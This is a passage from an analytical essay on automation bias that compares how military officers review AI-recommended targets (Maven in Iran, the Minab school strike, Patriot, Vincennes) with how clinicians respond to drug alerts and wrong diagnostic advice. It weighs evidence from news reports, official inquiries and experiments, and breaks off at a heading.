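The United States used Maven on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by an Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites reported totals of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 after about a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

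A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a review, because many people can review targets at once and do much of the work long before a war begins. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of Iranian targets that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers had scrutinized. A site on that list might have been reviewed for hours in 2015 and for a few minutes in 2026.

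Admiral Cooper said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to the Washington Institute. He could have meant the time needed to gather a target's files or to decide on a strike, and only the second would be evidence about review. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to check that a target is legitimate, but he gave no figure. Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed Project Maven, described to Albergotti a future risk that people will rely too much on machine outputs and cut human review short. Both men know the field well, but neither was describing a review he had watched in this war.

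The first-day figures don't establish an acceptance rate, because nobody has shown that the targets the machine suggested were the ones American forces struck. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which ran inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck more than 1,000 that day. Many of the sites struck probably came from the older list, and officers may have refused or postponed some of Claude's suggestions. Officials also describe a smaller role for the model. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and does not create targets directly.

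We can estimate how often a careful reviewer should disagree with Maven from the one published measure of its accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Suppose the software and the analysts looked at the same 100 objects. Even if the analysts were right about all 60 that Maven got right, they would also be right about another 24 that it got wrong. An analyst who examined each object independently would therefore disagree with Maven about at least 24 of them. If reviewers accepted nearly all of Maven's labels under the conditions of this comparison, they could not have been examining the images to their usual standard.

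We can't apply these figures to Iran with any confidence, because they are at least two years old and the software has changed. They also combine two kinds of mistake. An analyst can reject Maven's label if it marks a school bus as a missile launcher, but if Maven misses a camouflaged launcher, there is no label to reject. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times said that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged, which suggests that misses could account for much of the error. Identifying an object in an image is also only one part of deciding that a building is a lawful target.

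### The school in Minab

The most closely studied mistake of the war happened on its first day, when at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Airwars puts the full toll at 157 to 168.

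The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base and still stood inside the same outer wall. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. In images from December 2025, people appear to be playing in the yard. These details come from 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's reporting by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

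The American target records were out of date. According to Just Security's account of news reports, the core finding of a preliminary military inquiry was a targeting error caused by outdated Defense Intelligence Agency coding, the entry planners use to identify what a site is. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database.

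Several later checks could have caught the error. Albergotti's sources, former military officials familiar with the usual process, said that reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It's unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti writes that reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. More time would have helped them only if they had used it to check other sources. Albergotti notes that an internet search might have been enough, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

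The military's "no-strike" lists were another possible safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked in a Pentagon office for civilian protection, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. He said the office stopped updating it after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff.

In July 2026, CNN reported that the reviewers had been warned. Three sources said that critical databases carried alerts that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to Cohen's summary of that report in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". 袁 names the two databases, an older one called MIDB and a newer one called MARS, and describes pressure from Pentagon leaders on junior officers to supply targets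 quickly. Analysts used their limited time to update entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats, and left many lower-priority sites alone, including the one in Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but the findings never reached the database. All three articles rely on CNN's sources, so they count as one piece of evidence, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

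If CNN's sources are right, the decision resembles a doctor's override of a drug alert, because software warned people that something might be wrong and they went ahead in a hurry. The warning was also general, as many drug alerts are. It indicated that an entry was old, not that children were in the building. We don't know how many entries carried it. If thousands did, most of the sites were probably still military, and a commander who had learned this might have stopped treating the warning as informative. That would be close to alert fatigue, but CNN's sources describe haste, and nobody has tested whether fatigue played a part.

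#### Was AI at fault?

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. Albergotti's sources blamed people who failed to notice changes in satellite images or to record what they knew, and he argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. According to the Oman Observer, investigators examined whether an AI model or other data-processing software was responsible, but officials thought ordinary human error was more likely. The Washington Post (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. O'Connor, however, cites media reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

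Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI being at fault. The evidence suggests that a model did not pick out the school. The site was probably on a list that people had drawn up years earlier, and the mistake was already in the record. The charge of relying too much on AI is harder to assess, because O'Connor's article doesn't identify any output that people should have doubted. AI more plausibly contributed by speeding up the work. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can produce such errors faster. Software that lets planners prepare a thousand strikes in a day leaves analysts with a thousand old entries to check, even if it chose none of the targets.

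The Pentagon's inquiry might settle some of this. Its author, a general from outside Central Command, reportedly submitted a first version in April 2026, and Central Command kept it. Cohen's sources say the military never ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay resulted from years of failures. As of November 26, according to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's findings.

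The evidence that the military relied on an outdated record is fairly strong, since officials speaking to several news organizations agree about it and the satellite images are consistent with it. The evidence that commanders bypassed warnings is weaker, and the evidence that AI contributed is weaker still. Minab may not be evidence of how often people reject a machine's recommendations, because nobody has established that a machine recommended the target.

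### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two older cases have something the recent ones lack, which is a published official inquiry.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British defense ministry's inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had focused on recognizing threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and criticized its largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust its software.

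The Tornado shootdown is therefore the best-documented example of a person accepting a machine's wrong classification and killing someone, but one case can't show how often crews did so. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible encounters between Patriot units and friendly aircraft in the millions. Nearly all of them ended without a shot, but that could be because the system classified the planes correctly or because crews rejected its mistakes. To find out which, we would need a count of false classifications and of what crews did about them.

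While fighting Iranian gunboats in 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry compared the crew's reports with the ship's Aegis recordings. The crew had mistaken the climbing airliner for a descending F-14 fighter, although the recordings showed the airliner sending a civilian identification code. The ship launched its missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. O'Connor writes that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

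Soldiers do not always follow their machines. The crew that shot down Flight 655 either distrusted their displays or misread them, and acted against data that were correct. Following the data would have saved 290 lives. A rule that made it easier to go against the machine would not have prevented the shootdown.

The *Vincennes* case also shows that rejection rates can miss errors, even when every approval and refusal is logged. Aegis displayed an altitude and a code, and the crew drew the wrong conclusion. The system had not recommended that the crew leave the plane alone, so nobody rejected a recommendation.

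### Why the known cases all end in firing

The evidence supports some parts of each case much better than others.

| Case | What people did with the machine's output | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Acted against correct data | Ship's recordings, examined by an official inquiry | Strong on what happened, weaker on why |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Accepted a wrong classification | Official inquiries | Strong |
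| Minab, 2026 | Relied on an outdated record and reportedly bypassed warnings | Unnamed officials in several news outlets, and satellite images | Fairly strong on the record, moderate on the warnings, weak on any role for AI |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Reportedly approved targets after about 20 seconds | Six unnamed officers, whom the army contradicts | Moderate on hurried review in some units, weak on how often anyone refused |
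| Maven in Iran, 2026 | Unknown | Strike totals and comments by former officials | Strong on the pace of strikes, very weak on review |

People in these cases did not consistently trust or reject machines, but each time they acted on the information that favored firing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a system that indicated they were under attack, and the crew of the *Vincennes* went against data showing that they weren't. In Minab, commanders reportedly relied on a database entry that made the site a target and bypassed the alert that should have delayed the strike. People who expect an enemy may give more weight to signs of one, whether or not the signs come from a machine. That would explain both shootdowns, whereas automation bias alone does not explain the *Vincennes*.

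But this pattern may partly reflect which cases become public. When reviewers approve a strike on the wrong building, there are bodies, satellite images and sometimes an inquiry. When they correctly reject a recommendation, the people in the building never learn that they were on a list. Even a mistaken rejection usually leaves no public trace unless the target later attacks someone. Known cases will therefore consist largely of approved strikes, however often reviewers refuse.

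The totals from Iran have the same problem. Suppose American forces struck 13,000 targets after reviewers had rejected another 3,000. The rejection rate would be about 19%, but the published number of strikes would be the same if reviewers had rejected none.

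## Do soldiers simply trust machines more than doctors do?

Experiments go against the idea that officers approve machine recommendations and doctors dismiss them because the two professions attract or produce different kinds of people. According to this idea, armies teach obedience and speed, while medical training teaches doctors to rely on their own judgment. If that were right, soldiers should follow wrong machine advice more readily than other people do, and doctors should mostly resist it. The results contradict both predictions, but the military evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one experiment on students.

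### Cadets and the aircraft test

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using a guide to wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer.

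The experiment had nine conditions. In eight of them, the cadets received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was either right or wrong. In the ninth condition, the cadets received no advice and had no chance to change their answer.

The comparison group was 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They had done the same task in a 2022 survey described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

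The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The rates were 14% against 23% in the paper's summary tables and 6.5% against 11.6% in its main analysis, so in both the cadets switched a little over half as often. The paper counts switches to a wrong answer on the AI's advice only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer. Cadets made such switches in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the public.

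Those percentages understate how readily both groups followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

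Cadets also don't seem inclined by temperament to defer to machines. They switched about as often for the AI (6.5%) as for the human analyst (6.1%), but nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%). In the accompanying survey, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way. The cadets were nonetheless more enthusiastic than the public about AI's possible benefits.

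The cadets' better performance is harder to explain. They were much better at the task, answering 77% correctly in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People scoring near chance have little to lose by taking advice. The adjusted estimates allow for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, were mostly men, and came from a single country. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit.

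Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their own analysis gives this idea little support, because people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. However, the analysis could have missed a relationship that rises and then falls, like the one Horowitz and Kahn reported earlier.

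### The 44% figure

The paper also reports that cadets showed "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures don't support its conclusion that people in both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. If that conclusion were right, it would mean that future officers refuse good machine advice about as readily as doctors are accused of doing.

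The 516 cadet trials appear to be all the easier rounds with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice, which gives roughly 519. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so it should have been right in about 258 of the 516. The paper reports 229 cases of aversion, nearly all of those 258.

Cadets could refuse correct advice only when their first answer was wrong. If they were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, correct advice would have differed from their first answers only about 60 times, and even if they had guessed every answer, only about 129 times. So in most of the 229 cases, the cadet was probably right, the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly changed nothing. This would also explain why both groups scored close to 45%. About half of the advice was right, and people seldom switched.

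The count of wrong advice followed doesn't have this problem, because it includes only people who changed an answer. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that cadets were less easily misled than the public, but it doesn't establish how often they refused a correction they needed.

### Knowledge and confidence in nine countries

The 2022 survey is larger and covers more kinds of people. Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they represented only urban adults.

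Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched their answers on an AI's advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

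Confidence in one's own ability had an effect of similar size. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. People also didn't consistently prefer machines. They switched more often for the human adviser when both advisers had been tested extensively, but more often for the AI when both were still in testing.

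The switching rate counts both people who correct a wrong answer on good advice and people who abandon a right answer on bad advice, so the curve shows how readily people take advice and is only partly a measure of automation bias. The rate also differs by only nine percentage points between the most and least receptive levels of AI background, far less than the gap between overriding four in five drug alerts and rejecting almost no targets.

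Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft, because the task requires no special expertise. Later results from West Point count against this, because cadets and young members of the public behaved quite differently on the same task.

### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Medical researchers have long known that doctors do not reliably resist machines, which undermines the other half of the explanation. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. The definition that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use for soldiers comes from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in a medical informatics journal. In another review published there a few years later, Lyell and Coiera found that people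 made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Recent experiments have tested clinicians with advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received recommendations without errors, and the other half received some with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

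The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Participants didn't have to look at the AI's recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

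*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) does make that comparison, for clinicians deciding how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. With inaccurate AI advice, they were less accurate than they were alone, more often treating patients who didn't need it and failing to treat patients who did. When the software withheld some of its predictions, accuracy recovered only partly, to 55%.

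Of these experiments, a trial with pharmacists comes closest to the work of approving drugs or targets. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 American pharmacists to compare a picture of a filled medicine bottle with a reference image and accept or reject it. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with help from an AI. Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's verdict on the pill's features, while the others also saw how confident it was.

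| Experiment | Task | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Diagnosing written cases | 84.9%, with error-free advice | 73.3%, with errors in half the cases |
| *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* | Choosing treatment for respiratory failure | 62%, without AI | 50% |
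| Lester and colleagues | Accepting correctly filled bottles | 94.6%, without AI | 81.2%, when the AI gave only a verdict |

The pharmacists' results show that one group can look both skeptical and deferential. When the AI wrongly advised them to reject a correct bottle, pharmacists who saw only its verdict went against it 81.2% of the time. But the false warnings still more than tripled their rate of wrong rejections, from 5.4% when they worked alone to 18.8%.

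The more dangerous mistake, approving a bottle with the wrong drug in it, is harder to assess because each pharmacist saw only two cases in which the AI recommended it. The 15 pharmacists who saw only the AI's verdict caught 23 of 30 errors (76.7%), and the 15 who also saw its confidence caught 25 of 30 (83.3%). Pharmacists working alone caught 81.2%. The difference of two bottles between the AI groups could easily be chance.

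#### Agreement is not always deference

A doctor who agrees with a wrong machine might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during all of them, but the physicians could see it in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who hadn't seen it.

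The difference of 17 points could be due to chance (P = .09), but physicians made many of the same mistakes without prompting from the machine. Without the second figure, an evaluator might have blamed the machine for every mistake they shared. The same caution applies to officers who approve a wrong target, since some might have chosen it themselves from the same intelligence.

Taking advice can also be sensible even if it sometimes leads to mistakes. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of 225 decisions about difficult cases. A physician who is wrong that often has good reason to listen to a more accurate adviser. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, the assistant, despite its errors, raised the share of consultations in which the physician's top three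 diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. Whether such reliance is automation bias depends on how accurate the advice is and whether the physician could have spotted the errors.

### Experience matters more than profession

In medicine, the least experienced people tend to be the most easily misled. The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones.

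Other studies of medical imaging found a similar pattern with smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which the AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

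Medical training may offer little protection against trusting a mistaken machine when the task is unfamiliar. DHInsights reports on experiments in which an AI misclassified patients and physicians had to decide whether to give them a fictitious treatment. The physicians trusted the classifications despite evidence to the contrary. In one experiment, they also failed to notice that the treatment was useless. They did about as well as members of the public had done in an earlier study by the same team, whereas West Point cadets were harder to mislead than ordinary people. The tasks were too different to show that soldiers are more skeptical than doctors, but the results are the opposite of what the temperament explanation predicts.

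Clinicians who judge a case correctly may still act on a machine's wrong estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A person reviewing targets could similarly recognize that a building looks civilian but approve the strike anyway, assuming the system's output is based on information they don't have.

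#### The same doctors in both directions

Doctors also vary how much they defer from case to case. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians with and without a large language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and those who had been right resisted its wrong answer 64.6% of the time. The same group therefore rejected about a third of the corrections they needed and accepted about a third of the wrong answers they should have refused.

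Physicians resisted 92% of wrong answers that had no supporting citation but only 35% of those that had one. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so some may have seen support because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, a gap this large means that physicians do not have one fixed level of trust in machines.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, likewise found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, while others dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the software at all. In some studies, clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the system make errors, even though its overall performance was within the expected range.

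Some clinicians are harder on machines than on colleagues. In many breast screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had an AI do the first reading in about half of the cases and a radiologist do it in the rest. Four other radiologists then did the second reading, and were roughly twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI, mainly because they dismissed its false alarms.

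This may have been good judgment rather than distrust of the machine. The AI produced more false alarms than the human first readers did, and the second readers had seen a summary of its performance and common failures before they began. Some of its mistakes may also have been easy to spot. The radiologists corrected 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

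### Two services, two habits

Soldiers' attitudes to machines vary too. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis work in much the same way, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita show that the two services taught people to use them differently. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot, and critics said its training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgment. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track, even though Aegis could do this itself. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction.

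The Army and the Navy recruit from the same country, so this contrast probably comes from organization more than temperament. It is still weak evidence about behavior, because it is based on doctrine, training documents and a few accidents.

Teaching people to doubt a machine also doesn't guarantee restraint. Under the same Navy manual, crews were to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct identification signal. A sailor who followed that instruction would distrust the equipment and still fire.

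An organization can also make individual trust almost irrelevant. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if an army's procedures require personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the commanders who wrote the procedures, not from the operator's bias. This may have been the case with the officers who reportedly approved Lavender's targets despite knowing its error rate.

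### What a classroom leaves out

The aircraft test put cadets under some time pressure, but they weren't tired or afraid, and no superior was waiting for more targets. They received course credit for taking part, so a wrong answer carried no penalty. The stakes were also low for clinicians in these experiments, who worked with simulated patients, old scans or pictures of pills. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, or the fear of missing an attack might make them accept any warning of one. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

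The cadet study's most important omission is probably hierarchy. A cadet who disagreed with the algorithm only had to keep the first answer. An officer who rejects a target may have to explain the decision to a commander who wants the strike, whereas a doctor who overrides a drug alert usually only has to meet the software's requirements. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest testing such organizational influences with teams in a laboratory.

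The aircraft test may also have made it unusually easy to stay alert, because it had only ten rounds and the AI was wrong in about half of them. An army would be unlikely to use a system that was wrong that often, and a reviewer might see hundreds of recommendations in a shift. If Lyell and Coiera are right that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate, officers could follow a better system's occasional mistakes at a rate well above the cadets' 8.3%.

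Given these gaps, soldiers in combat could defer to machines far more than cadets did in a classroom. But their circumstances would be the cause, and doctors in the same circumstances might do the same. Differences in personnel could still matter in particular units, especially if inexperienced people review the targets. Temperament is a poor explanation for the whole contrast, though. The one military group that researchers tested directly was harder to mislead than the public, and clinicians, who override most drug alerts, often follow wrong diagnostic advice from machines.

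## Does it matter whether the human or the machine proposes first?

If soldiers and doctors trust machines about equally readily, the contrast might come from whether the human or the machine proposes first. A doctor chooses a drug before the software displays a warning, while an officer reviews a target that software has already selected. On this account, hurried people in both settings let the first proposal stand because that is easiest, so the doctor clicks past the warning and the officer approves the strike.

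### Counting changes to the first proposal

We can compare the two settings by counting how often the second party's response changes the first proposal. O'Sullivan and colleagues' pooled override rate of about 80% implies that doctors change roughly 20% of the orders that trigger drug-interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from about 4% to 45%. These figures assume that every alert a doctor doesn't override leads to a different order, which would be false if, for example, a doctor cancelled an order and re-entered it a minute later. If the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine are right, target reviewers changed almost none of the machine's proposals.

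By this count, the two patterns go in the same direction and differ only in degree. At the two Riyadh hospitals, where doctors overrode 97.3% of alerts, the alerts changed fewer than 3% of orders. That would be hard to distinguish from what the Israeli officers described.

The two rates still have different denominators. Prescribing software checks every order but flags only a few, so the 20% is a share of flagged orders, whereas an officer sees every target on the list. A closer match to the officer's rejection rate would be the share of *all* prescriptions that the alerts change. In Leuven, the system issued fewer than one "very severe" alert per hundred prescriptions, and doctors overrode 88.2% of these alerts, so they changed at most about 12 prescriptions in 10,000. Most prescriptions are presumably appropriate, so this low figure doesn't mean the software is failing. Similarly, officers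 could reject few targets without the review failing.

The recoding also hides a difference in authority. The software can warn against a prescription, but the doctor decides. The doctor is therefore judging a choice he or she has just made, while the officer is judging one that the machine proposed. The first proposal may survive for partly different reasons in the two cases.

### Why a first proposal tends to survive

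In both settings, a careful response to the machine's output takes more work than a quick one. A doctor who heeds a warning may have to find another drug and work out a new dose, but can dismiss it with a click. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* cites one study in which clinicians closed most alerts in less than three seconds, and another in which emergency physicians took about seven. An officer who properly examines a recommendation has to open the intelligence behind it, and a long list means repeating that work many times. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an Israeli intelligence source who said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

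Commitment applies mainly to the doctor. People find it hard to reverse their decisions, which *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) connects to research on sunk costs and on the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The paper also cites a finding that people regret reversed decisions more, even when the reversal improved the result. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran into this problem while designing an AI tool that warns clinicians about possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first ran the check when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the check to when a clinician finishes each part of the record.

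A default, meaning the option that takes effect unless someone changes it, can influence people's choices without their noticing. *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews with 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons whose software had lowered the preset number of opioid doses from 30 to 12. None of them knew about the change, yet ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and some of those ten believed they hadn't. Some surgeons said keeping the preset number was less work, while others took it as a sign of what they ought to prescribe. An officer could read a target list the same way, assuming that somebody had good grounds for including each name.

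The need to justify a departure fits the theory less well. Drug software usually requires a reason from a doctor who overrides a warning but not from one who obeys it, which should favor the warning. But doctors can easily meet this requirement by choosing a reason from a menu. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports 177 different reasons from the menus of ten American sites. Three kinds accounted for 78% of overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Someone who rejects a strike may find it harder to justify that decision to a commander who wants it.

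### When the software fills in the order

If the theory is right, clinicians should become much more compliant when the software makes the first proposal. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert* (Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues, 2022) tested this at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, using a hepatitis C blood test that state law required hospitals to offer. At first, an alert interrupted clinicians and prompted them to order the test or give a reason for not doing so. Later, the hospitals replaced the alert with an order for the test, already ticked, among the orders clinicians routinely place when admitting a patient. Clinicians who didn't want the test had to untick it and give a reason. The researchers randomized which hospital switched first.

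Clinicians ordered the test for 42.4% of 4,405 patients under the alert and for 80.5% of 3,229 patients when it was already ticked. Both versions prompted clinicians for a reason if they refused, so the need for justification can't explain the gap. But the trial can't separate the effect of the tick from the effect of convenience, because the new version also saved clicks and fitted into work clinicians were already doing.

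Other hospitals have had similar results. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine changes to defaults, and the original researchers reported an improvement after every one. In the most convincing case, a hospital preselected a platelet count after transfusions, and orders for the test rose from 7% to 59.4% of transfusions, then fell to 7.5% when the hospital removed the default. Another hospital removed a default for continuous heart monitoring, and the share of patients with an order for it dropped from 79.1% to 21.3%. Many of the reviewed studies were weak, and three of those on defaults were at serious risk of bias. One of the improvements was also only partial. When software that had no preset number of opioid tablets began to suggest 10 or 20, prescriptions for 10 became more common, but the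 average number of tablets did not change.

| Order that the software preselected | Ordered before | Ordered with the default | Not ordered despite the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C test (Mehta and colleagues) | 42.4%, with an alert | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| Platelet count after a transfusion (Raban and colleagues) | 7.0% | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Red-cell measurement after a transfusion (Raban and colleagues) | 8.3% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
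| Breathing test for asthma patients (Raban and colleagues) | 18.8% | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash (Raban and colleagues) | 55.3% | 90.4% | 9.6% |

These defaults are mostly orders that somebody had good reason to encourage, so accepting them was usually right. Approving a misidentified target is more like accepting a default that is wrong for the patient. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, an interview study, reports that hospital doctors sometimes accept an incorrect order that the software has filled in, and pharmacists have to catch it. The interviews don't show how often this happens.

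#### Coming first is not enough

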